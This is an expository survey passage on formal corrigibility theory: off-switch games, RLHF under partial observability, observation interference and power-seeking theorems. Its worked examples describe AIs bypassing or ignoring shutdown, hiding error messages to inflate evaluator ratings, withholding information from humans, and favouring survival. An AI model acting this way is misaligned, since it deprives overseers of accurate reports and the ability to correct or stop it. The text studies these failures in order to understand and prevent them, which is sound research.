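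However, one conclusion does depend on the bell curve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more uncertain the AI is, the stronger its incentive to wait. They measured uncertainty by the variance, and with a bell curve of fixed mean, a larger variance always means more expected harm that a veto could prevent. That isn't true of every belief. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 0 and a 10% chance of being worth 100. Its mean is 10, the same as for the first hotel, and its variance is larger, 900 against 833. But the action can never do harm, so the AI gains nothing by waiting.

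### Whether the AI must maximise expected value

Neth raises a different doubt, about how the AI makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. By that theorem, free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off if, among other things, the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation. Neth points out that Good's theorem "makes substantive assumptions". An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable, and an advanced AI might reasonably doubt that its own updating will go as planned.

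These objections apply less to the original game than to Good's theorem. When the human knows U and never errs, waiting does at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, not just on average, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to avoid waiting. The AI also doesn't have to interpret a veto correctly, because the human's decision takes effect anyway. Expected-utility maximisation is thus only a convenience in the original theorem, but it becomes a substantive assumption once the human can err, because waiting can then turn out worse than the alternatives.

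Neth's second objection is that the AI might misunderstand the answer, for instance by hearing "yes" as "no" over a noisy line. This affects the AI's decision in the same way as human error. In the second hotel example, the AI would book without asking if the line reversed more than about 1.2% of answers.

### Free answers and a single round

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relaxed three assumptions of the original game: that human feedback is free, that the game lasts one round and that the human is rational. ("CIRL" is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework to which the game belongs, and a "corrigible" AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

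They discuss the cost of feedback informally, using the example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. In the hotel examples, waiting gains 8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so if each question costs 1, the AI asks about the first hotel and books the second without asking. However small the cost, an AI that is confident enough will skip the question. The assumption that feedback is free is therefore substantive for the conclusion that waiting is never worse, though an AI that is unsure enough will still ask when the cost is moderate.

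To test the effect of more rounds, Freedman and Gleave imagine a 100-round game with two possible actions, a and b, worth −1 and 1. In their version, the AI has to carry out a shutdown order itself, and the human can only approve the AI's proposal or order a shutdown. The AI proposes a, and the human orders a shutdown. The AI would comply if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left it concludes that a is bad and b may be good, so it stays on and proposes b.

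Freedman and Gleave repair this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. If a rational human orders a shutdown when they could have said "wait", the AI can infer that none of the remaining actions is worth taking, so it has no reason to stay on. The original game didn't need the extra reply because rejecting a proposal and ordering a shutdown have the same consequences in a single round. In a longer game the two must be distinguished, and the assumption that the human can do so is substantive. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar separation in its model, where the human's message contains a shutdown command alongside their preferences about other matters.

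The repair makes the other assumptions harder to defend. In a long game the AI may propose a long plan, which people find hard to judge, so the assumption of a rational human becomes less plausible. The human could instead approve one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds, and so does the time and effort they take. The failures in these examples are mostly mild, since the AI pauses or makes another proposal instead of carrying out the action the human rejected.

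### When the AI has the wrong payoffs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes worse failures, which arise because the AI and the human no longer have exactly the same payoffs. In Carey's game, the AI chooses between a safe path, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the AI considers both equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus in the AI's version of the payoffs, and the AI does not allow for this possibility.

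A faulty AI values the risky path at 2 or 54, so it prefers that path to the safe one whatever θ is. It takes the risky path against the human's advice and then ignores the order to shut down. When θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives them a positive average payoff, and adding an off switch does not help.

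A hard-coded rule that the AI must obey shutdown orders does help, because the human can then ask for the safe path and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. This gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, a faulty AI takes that route and the losses return.

Payoffs do not have to match exactly for the original derivation to work. Suppose the AI's payoff always has the same sign as the human's, though perhaps a different size, and the AI knows this. The human then vetoes exactly those actions that are also bad by the AI's standard, so the argument for waiting still holds. In Carey's example, the AI's payoff has the wrong sign, and the AI is certain the sign is right. Agreement about which actions are harmful is a design condition, since the AI's builders have to make it true. Carey objects that an off switch is for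 occasions when the builders have made a mistake. A guarantee that depends on correct payoffs is unlikely to hold on those occasions.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the games so far, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. That is unlikely to be true of the systems that worry people most, which may have more sensors than their users and compute much faster. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each player a private observation of the world and otherwise keeps the rules of the original game. It still assumes identical payoffs, free feedback, a single round and a rational human.

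In the main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The AI has either legacy code for the job, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code yields the payoffs below, and not running it yields 0.

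| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, hence the −5, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 refuses, because the payoff would be either +3 or −5, an average of −1. A human with version 2.0 agrees, because the payoff would be either −1 or +5, an average of 2. The code runs only in the bottom row, so the overall average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

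Suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking but asks first when it has modern code. When asked, the human still refuses if they have version 1.0 and agrees if they have version 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. So the AI bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the AI wants.

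A human who could see both facts would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the AI could leave every decision to them. When the human cannot see the code, always waiting misses the +3, because a human with version 1.0 can't tell that case from the −5 and refuses both. The AI gains the +3 if it runs legacy code without asking. This incurs the −1 when the human has version 2.0, but so does always waiting, because that human agrees to run the code whenever asked.

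A human who knows the AI's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern, but the AI would behave the same way even if the human didn't make that inference. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores anything the AI's decision to ask might reveal. In this example, that human would still refuse with version 1.0 and agree with version 2.0, so the AI would still do best by running legacy code without asking.

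An AI that bypasses the switch for the human's benefit is still a concern. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. Carey's faulty AI also believes it is acting for the human's benefit, and in practice people outside the system may be unable to tell a helpful bypass from a mistaken one.

### What the human has to know

The file deletion example shows that the theorem can fail if we drop the assumption that the human sees everything and change nothing else. But Garber and colleagues found that a weaker condition, which they call *redundant observations*, can replace it. The AI's observation is redundant if it reveals nothing about the state of the world beyond what the human's observation reveals. Formally, O(AI) is independent of S given O(human), where S is the state and O is each player's observation. They prove in Proposition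 4.3 that, under this condition, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait.

The proof begins with a modified game in which the AI sees exactly what the human sees. The human can make every decision there at least as well as the AI, so always waiting is optimal for the AI. The AI has no more information in the original game than in the modified one, so the best possible payoff cannot be higher. An AI that always waits and its human partner earn the same payoff in both games, because their choices depend only on what the human sees. Their strategies are therefore optimal in the original game too.

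Under this condition, the human may still be ignorant of a great deal. Suppose the human in the file deletion example could see the code as well as the version number, but neither player knew whether the disk was about to fail. The human would not see the whole state and would sometimes approve a disastrous deletion, but the AI would still have no reason to overrule them, because it would know no more about the disk than they did. The human also doesn't need to know what the AI has observed. If the AI sees only a blurred copy of the human's screen, the human may not know which parts it misread, but the AI learns nothing from the copy that is not on the screen.

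The premise that the human sees everything thus combines a tractability assumption with a substantive one, as the premise Y = aX does. The theorem needs the human to know at least as much as the AI, and full observability for the human is a convenient way to guarantee this. For a real system, the relevant question is what the AI has observed that its user has not. This is often easier to answer than whether the user knows everything that matters, though the answer may be just as worrying.

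Proposition 4.3 is weaker than the original theorem in one respect. It establishes only that some optimal policy always waits, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that waiting is strictly better whenever the AI is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the human and the AI see the same things, they can decide equally well, so always waiting and never waiting are both optimal. The AI has a reason to wait only if the human knows something it doesn't, such as their own preferences.

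### More information and less deference

Garber and colleagues show that the AI does not always wait more often as the human learns more. Their example is a second version of the file deletion game, with three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code. The human again sees the row and the AI sees the column.

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
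| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When that digit is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so the human refuses. When it is 2, the human agrees. If the AI always waits, the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. No other policy does better, so the AI always waits, even though it can see the type of code and the human cannot. Redundant observations are enough to make waiting optimal, but this case shows they are not necessary.

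If the human can see the full version number and the AI always waits, the human refuses only with version 1.0, and the average payoff is 7/6. The AI can do better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. With the extra digit, the human then blocks only the case worth −5, which raises the average to 8/6. The better-informed human is better off, but the AI now bypasses the off switch half the time.

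Taking information away from the AI can have the same effect. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which may contain few, some or many. The programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. If the AI can distinguish all three levels, it acts alone only when there are many bugs and waits otherwise. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

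Garber and colleagues prove that giving either player more information never reduces the best payoff the two can achieve together. But their examples show that more information can make the AI wait less often. People who want an AI to accept oversight therefore can't assume that informing the user better will make it do so.

If the AI can report everything it has observed, its private knowledge no longer gives it an advantage, and always waiting for the human's decision is optimal again. In the first file deletion game, the AI only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". The human then decides, and the average payoff rises to 2. But if the human instead tells the AI the version number, the AI can decide alone and never wait, and the average payoff is also 2.

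A limited channel can be worse than none. In one of their examples, the AI makes one of three observations, the first two of which are rare. With no messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it waits only after the rare observations, and it uses the messages to tell the human which of them it has made. With three, it can report everything and can always wait again. If each rare observation has a probability of 5%, the share of cases in which the AI waits goes from 100% to 10% and back to 100%. (The printed payoffs leave always waiting tied for best when there are two messages, but a small increase in one of them breaks the tie and gives the stated result.)

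Builders could try to design for redundancy by having an AI report whatever it has observed before it acts. In these games honest reporting needs no enforcement, because the players have the same payoffs. Even then, an AI may gain by withholding information from a less sophisticated human. Garber and colleagues give an example with the human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. Showing this human more detail lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because the human starts to refuse an action that the AI would have proposed only when it was good. Gaps in what people can see cause a related problem when an AI learns from their ratings, as the next section describes.

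### The assumptions that remain

Garber and colleagues list the assumptions they kept: one round, a rational human, free feedback and common payoffs. They also assume finite sets of states and observations, though they say that most of their proofs work without this. The exception is the theorem that information never reduces the best payoff, because it relies on an earlier result that other researchers proved only for finite sets. Finiteness is therefore a tractability assumption for most of the paper's results, but its role in that theorem is an open question. The analysis also assumes that the players find the best pair of policies, which the paper shows is computationally hard in general.

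Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, though usually in games that also differ in other ways. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human make mistakes when communicating their preferences, which the AI estimates from what the human communicates. The AI never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but with an imperfectly rational human, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. In the original analysis, too, an AI that was certain of U had no reason to wait for someone who might err. The paper leaves repeated interaction to future work.

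*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game of Garber and colleagues but replaces the single shared payoff with several separate terms for the AI, including one for deference. The terms are weighted so that the reward for completing the task cannot outweigh deference. The AI waits because its builders made waiting valuable in itself, so the result does not depend on the human knowing more than the AI does. The paper proves the result for one round and gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for many steps, which is covered in the later discussion of finite horizons.

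*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines when an AI that reasons only one round ahead still finds the best policy for a longer interaction. One obstacle is that the human's behaviour may not reveal enough about their goal. If the human's action would be optimal under either of two goals, an AI that infers goals in the usual way cannot become certain which one the human has, however rational it takes them to be. This matters in a longer game because the AI chooses its next proposal based on what it inferred from the last one.

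Other papers add more agents. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) generalises the game to several AIs and finds that, in particular cases, builders can get the AIs to defer by giving them suitable beliefs about the human's rationality and about which game they are playing. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether AIs that would each defer on their own still defer as a group.

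The original game also assumes that the human's decision about the switch is the AI's *only* source of information about U. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is not among the game's rules, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged it, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats it alongside the more familiar conditions about uncertainty and human rationality. If there were another source, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. If that source revealed U exactly, the AI could do as well without the human as with them, and any drawback to asking, or any chance that the human would answer wrongly, would give it a reason to act alone.

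## Learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what happened

The human in the off-switch game decides whether to allow an action that the AI has already proposed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, lets people influence an AI earlier, by judging samples of its behaviour. In the simplest version, an evaluator compares two trajectories, each the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task, and picks the better one. An algorithm infers a reward from many such choices, and the developers train the AI to maximise it.

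The standard theory assumes that the evaluator sees all of both trajectories. It also applies the soft-max rule from the off-switch game to the comparison, so the evaluator prefers trajectory s to trajectory s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here G is the return, the total reward of a trajectory after any discounting, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better of two trajectories. A larger β means fewer errors here, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. With β = 1, an evaluator who picks one trajectory 73% of the time must value it 1 unit more than the other, because σ(1) is about 0.73. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that enough of these percentages determine every trajectory's return, up to a shared constant. The percentages therefore also determine the best policy.

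Real evaluators often miss things. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Training on how things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, dropped the assumption that the evaluator sees everything and kept the rest of the theory. The AI still sees the whole state. The evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o, and has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind it. They choose by the soft-max rule, but they compare the returns they expect under this belief. The algorithm ignores all this and treats each choice as a judgement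 of the actual trajectory. If each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns

G_obs(s) = the average of G under the belief B(· | o),

where o is what the evaluator sees when s happens. Training then maximises how good the AI's behaviour looks.

In the paper's main example, an AI installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The AI can also discard error messages, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and is worth −6, because the human evaluator dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the AI may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure.

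Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely. The evaluator then values a log that mentions only the drivers at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and a log with a visible failure at −4, so hiding the failure improves the AI's rating. The table gives the average returns for this case and for one in which CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers means a hidden failure.

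| After installing the drivers, the AI… | First case: true | First case: apparent | Second case: true | Second case: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training produces an AI that hides errors, although logging them is better for the human. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the AI's behaviour looks better than the best policy's and the evaluator overestimates it more. In the second case, the AI should stop, but training makes it attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than a silence that seems suspicious. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value so that the evaluator will underestimate its behaviour less.

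Making the evaluator more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In the first case, the AI no longer hides errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6. But if the chance of success is above zero and below a third, stopping is best, and no level of suspicion will make training lead to it. Stopping produces the same log as a failed attempt with hidden errors, but such attempts sometimes visibly succeed, so attempting with errors hidden always looks better to the evaluator.

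Lang and colleagues prove that whenever partial observation makes training choose a policy that isn't truly the best, and the truly best policies look worse to the evaluator, at least one of these two failures occurs. The proof is short. For any policy,

average overestimate − average underestimate = apparent return − true return.

The policy that training chooses has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the difference between apparent and true return is larger for it. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the chosen policy must have a higher average overestimate than the best policy, a lower average underestimate, or both.

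### Which assumptions keep the failures out

The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The argument that sorts failures into overestimates and underestimates does not use this assumption, so there it is only a convenience. The proof uses it one step earlier, to show that the algorithm learns exactly G_obs. With random observations, the algorithm sees choice percentages averaged over what the evaluator might have seen, and these do not translate directly into differences in G_obs.

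The failures don't depend on the soft-max rule either. Lang and colleagues give an example with a poor option, a second-best option and a best option, where the last two look identical when they work. The best option occasionally goes wrong and visibly produces the poor outcome. Whatever rule evaluators use, they must rate identical observations equally. If they prefer the observation of success, training picks the second-best option, which produces it every time. If they prefer the observation of the poor outcome, training picks the poor option.

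Full observability, by contrast, did rule out the failures, though a weaker assumption could replace it. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true returns are equal for every policy if the evaluator knows which policy the AI is following, understands the environment and updates their beliefs perfectly. In the first case above, an evaluator who knew that the AI hid its errors would treat silence as certain failure. The apparent return from hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3, and training would select the policy that logs them. The evaluator still couldn't see what had happened in any single attempt, but their overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

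So the substantive part of the premise is that the evaluator's errors cancel for every policy that training might choose. This is guaranteed if the evaluator sees everything. Otherwise, the evaluator's beliefs must change correctly each time training changes the AI, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Feedback would also add little in that case, since an evaluator who knew the policy and the environment this well could calculate the policy's average return without watching anything.

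### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Another remedy is to give the algorithm a description of what the evaluator believes. If an evaluator praises the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the algorithm can then treat the praise as approval of grasping.

Sometimes this recovers the true return. Suppose two options are worth −1 and 2, the evaluator considers them equally likely beforehand, and an observation identifies the option correctly two-thirds of the time. The evaluator then assigns the two observations expected values of 0 and 1. Noise has reduced the difference from 3 to 1, but an algorithm that knows the error rate can restore it by multiplying by 3. Full observability was therefore a tractability assumption for this conclusion.

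Learning from feedback is harder when different trajectories always look the same to the evaluator. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI turned error messages off. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, their feedback shows only that the two kinds of success have an average value of 10. Values of 10 and 10 fit the feedback, and so do −80 with messages on and 100 with messages off. An AI trained on the second pair would turn the messages off, even though the algorithm had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

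Lang and colleagues describe the remaining ambiguity exactly. Let **Γ** be the matrix that converts rewards for states into returns for trajectories, and let **B** be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs. Besides a constant, the feedback leaves undetermined any change to the return that lies in

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

A change to the return function is in ker **B** if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation, so the evaluator would never notice it. It is in im **Γ** if some reward on states could produce it. The feedback determines the return function, up to a constant, exactly when the only change in both ker **B** and im **Γ** is zero.

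A second example has no ambiguity. The AI installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for it, and the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. A log with no NumPy entry may therefore mean success or no attempt. But the evaluator can also compare doing nothing with a failed attempt to install NumPy without Python, which shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. The algorithm can add that 1 to the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, which gives the value of installing Python and stopping. It can then calculate the value of a successful NumPy installation from this and the evaluator's known beliefs about what a missing entry means.

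This calculation works only because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states. If a failure could reduce the return more after Python than before it, the value of stopping would be uncertain again. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations are deterministic and some trajectories look the same, the belief matrix alone always leaves some ambiguity. The state-based reward is therefore a substantive assumption for recovering the return here, although it looks like part of the standard notation.

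They tested both algorithms on a simulated evaluator, using the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of different trajectories. In four settings of the two examples, the standard algorithm never found the best policy, while the one that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback left the return ambiguous. The simulated evaluator followed the theory exactly, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method would work with people. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose two equally good options look alike to the evaluator, and a third, visibly different, is better. The standard algorithm picks the third. An algorithm that knows the evaluator can't tell the first two apart might offset a very low value for one with an enormous value for the other, and pick that one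 instead.

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the return. But the constant of proportionality can be large. In the example with two noisy options, if observations were correct 51% of the time, the algorithm would have to multiply the evaluator's difference by 50 to recover the true difference. If it assumed 52%, it would multiply by 25 and get half the true difference.

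People also don't assign probabilities to entire sequences of states. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator who judges *features* of a trajectory, such as whether a proof is correct, and believes each to be present to some degree. They replace the assumption that the return is a sum of rewards for states with the assumption that it is a weighted sum of features. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. For example, if people always believed that code was exactly as reliable as it was readable, their feedback would reveal only the combined value of the two.

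Lang and Forré also show that the algorithm can use another model in place of the evaluator's exact features, provided that this model can represent every return and every pattern of feedback compatible with the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They make a preliminary proposal to build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The two requirements can conflict, since a more flexible model is more likely to include the truth but may also leave more possibilities open.

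RLHF theory has since been extended to other kinds of uncertainty. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies an agent whose own observations are noisy, and bounds how much errors in its world model affect the reward it learns. *RLHS* (2025) attributes the failures of RLHF to human uncertainty in general, whether about what has happened or what will happen. It proposes asking for feedback in hindsight, because people are less uncertain about outcomes they have already experienced. This would help with a hidden CUDA failure if the user had tried to run something that needed CUDA before giving the rating.

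### When a helpful assistant limits what the human sees

An AI trained on approval may hide things because hiding them earns approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an AI that shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to hide things. In an assistance game, as in the off-switch game, the AI and the human share a reward that only the human knows. An action *interferes with observations* if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world but gave the human more information.

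An assistant that shares the human's goal has no incentive to hide a failed installation. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human declines and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

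Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything it observes from their own observations. This condition is stricter than the redundancy condition in the off-switch game. If an optimal assistant does interfere, it can switch to the more informative action, and the human can ignore the extra information and behave as before. To do this, the human must know when the assistant would have interfered, which they can work out only if they know what it has observed.

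If the assistant has private information, it may hide things to communicate. Suppose a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The human can then choose well even by taking the shortened list at face value. Showing the full list would be worse, however the human responded to it. If the assistant could send unlimited messages without penalty, the full list would be equally good, because the assistant could also say which versions will work.

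A human who knows the assistant's policy also learns from the shortened list that every version on it is compatible, which the full list would not show. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense. As with the evaluator in RLHF, knowing the AI's policy can make up for not seeing everything.

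In one simulation, a human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for each product shown, and the assistant sees the second for some of them and can hide products. Over 30,000 trials per setting, hiding products did nothing but harm when the assistant had no private information, and became more helpful as it gained some. The average value of the chosen product can be calculated exactly when the assistant sees two of the second numbers and the human always picks the visible product with the highest first number. It is 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 if it hides the product it expects to be worst, and 1.21 if it hides all but one. If the human chooses at random, hiding all but one raises the average from 1 to 1.21.

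The assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn the human's preferences. Suppose a human is picking one of two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, so the human would choose by brand. The assistant will later choose between ordinary machines and machines with graphics chips on the human's behalf, with ten times as much at stake, so it would benefit from knowing which kind the human prefers. It can find out by making one of the two computers look as if it has a graphics chip. This incentive exists even if the assistant has no private information. The human could remove it by using the choice as a code, picking the first computer to signal a preference for graphics chips, but people are unlikely to do that unless they have agreed on the code beforehand. If the human and the assistant could communicate freely, the human could just state the preference.

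Human error is another reason to interfere. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A human who reads the full manual page learns which setting is better and by how much, while one who reads a short summary learns only which is better. A human who follows the soft-max rule with β = 1 averages 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. With the manual, they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1. With the summary, they always expect a difference of 4 and pick the wrong setting less than 2% of the time.

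Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula has no term for length. The result comes from the soft-max pattern of errors. With a noisier human (β = 0.3), the manual is better, yielding about 3.41 against 3.07. If the human instead erred 5% of the time regardless of the stakes, both pages would yield 3.8 and the assistant would have no reason to withhold the manual. The soft-max rule was a tractability assumption for the trade-off between confidence and human error in the off-switch game, but it is a substantive assumption here.

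## Power-seeking theorems: Markov dynamics, state-based rewards and discounting

The assistants in the previous two sections mostly shared the human's goal. Another group of theorems describes what an AI would do under most of the goals it might have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Researchers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

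*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) states the power-seeking thesis precisely for one class of models. It assumes a finite MDP, a reward that depends only on the state, and an agent that sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. It proves that if the environment has certain symmetries, most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states make it optimal to keep options open.

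### One dead end and three rooms

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to a switch that permanently turns the agent off, and the right corridor leads to three rooms. The agent spends one step in whichever corridor it takes. If it goes right, it then picks one of the rooms and stays there forever.

If the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, the rewards at the fork and in the corridors don't matter, because it spends only two steps there. That leaves four end states, "off" and the three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to them. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of these and a room gets it in the other 18, so three-quarters of the orderings favour survival. This count doesn't assume any aversion to being off. Most orderings favour survival because there are three rooms, and each is the best outcome as often as "off" is.

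The general proof pairs up reward functions. For any reward function that makes left the only optimal choice, it swaps the rewards of the two corridors and swaps the rewards of "off" and the first room. The agent can now get on the right everything it could previously get on the left, at the same times, so right becomes the only optimal choice. Making the same swaps again restores the original, so no two reward functions share a partner. Right is therefore the only optimal choice at least as often as left is.

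To make this general, Turner and colleagues describe each of the agent's options by how often it visits each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ. The right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every left-hand option into a right-hand one. The *orbit* of a reward function R is the set of all its rearrangements. If the right side contains a copy of the left, and the agent can get to either side only by taking that turn at the fork, then for every R and every γ

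#{R′ in the orbit of R: right is optimal and left is not} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R: left is optimal and right is not}.

The paper uses "most" in this sense throughout, so "most" allows for a tie. The paper states the result for probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case.

### How the count depends on γ

With discounting, the corridors matter too. Let l and r be the rewards of the left and right corridors, x the reward of being off and m the reward of the best room. After dividing out common factors, right is better when

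(1 − γ)r + γm > (1 − γ)l + γx.

As γ approaches 0, only the corridors' rewards affect the choice, and half of the reward orderings favor each direction. At exactly 0, the agent values only the reward of the fork, where it already is, so every choice is equally good. Turner and colleagues therefore define this case as a limit. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, going right is better 50% of the time when γ is close to 0, 67.5% of the time at γ = 0.5, and 75% of the time when γ is close to 1. In this example, γ changes the strength of the tendency to favor going right but never reverses it.

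That is because the two sides match step for step. Suppose we remove the left corridor, so that turning left switches the agent off at once. Every option on the right still includes a step in a corridor, but the option on the left does not. The right side therefore no longer contains a copy of the left, so the theorem for every γ does not apply. Right is now better when (1 − γ)r + γm > x. Let γ be 0.1, and give the six remaining states the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in some order. In 384 of the 720 possible orders, the agent does better by turning itself off. For instance, a reward of 0.99 forever is worth more than one step at 1 followed by 0.6 forever.

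Turner and colleagues prove other results for cases like this, but only for average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. Average reward depends only on how often the agent visits each state in the long run, so the missing corridor makes no difference, and three-quarters of the orderings again favour survival. The paper's conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments, including Pac-Man, rests on these results.

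The paper extends its results about power (measured as described below) to values of γ slightly below 1, but not its results about which action is optimal. In the example without the left corridor, no single value of γ is close enough to 1 for every reward function. If being off is worth 0.6, the best room 0.61 and the corridor 0, the agent goes right only if γ exceeds about 0.984, which corresponds to expecting about 60 more steps. How much the future counts is therefore a substantive assumption, as it was for the agent that incurred a penalty for resisting shutdown.

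### Power and optimal behaviour

The power of a state, as Turner and colleagues define it, is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

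Optimal agents don't seek power by definition, because a powerful state may be out of the way. This is so even if power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", as Joseph Carlsmith writes in a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leaves three end states within reach, and going north-east leaves only two of the same three. North leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour unless the best end state is the one that can be reached only by going north. For an agent that hardly discounts, north is therefore optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

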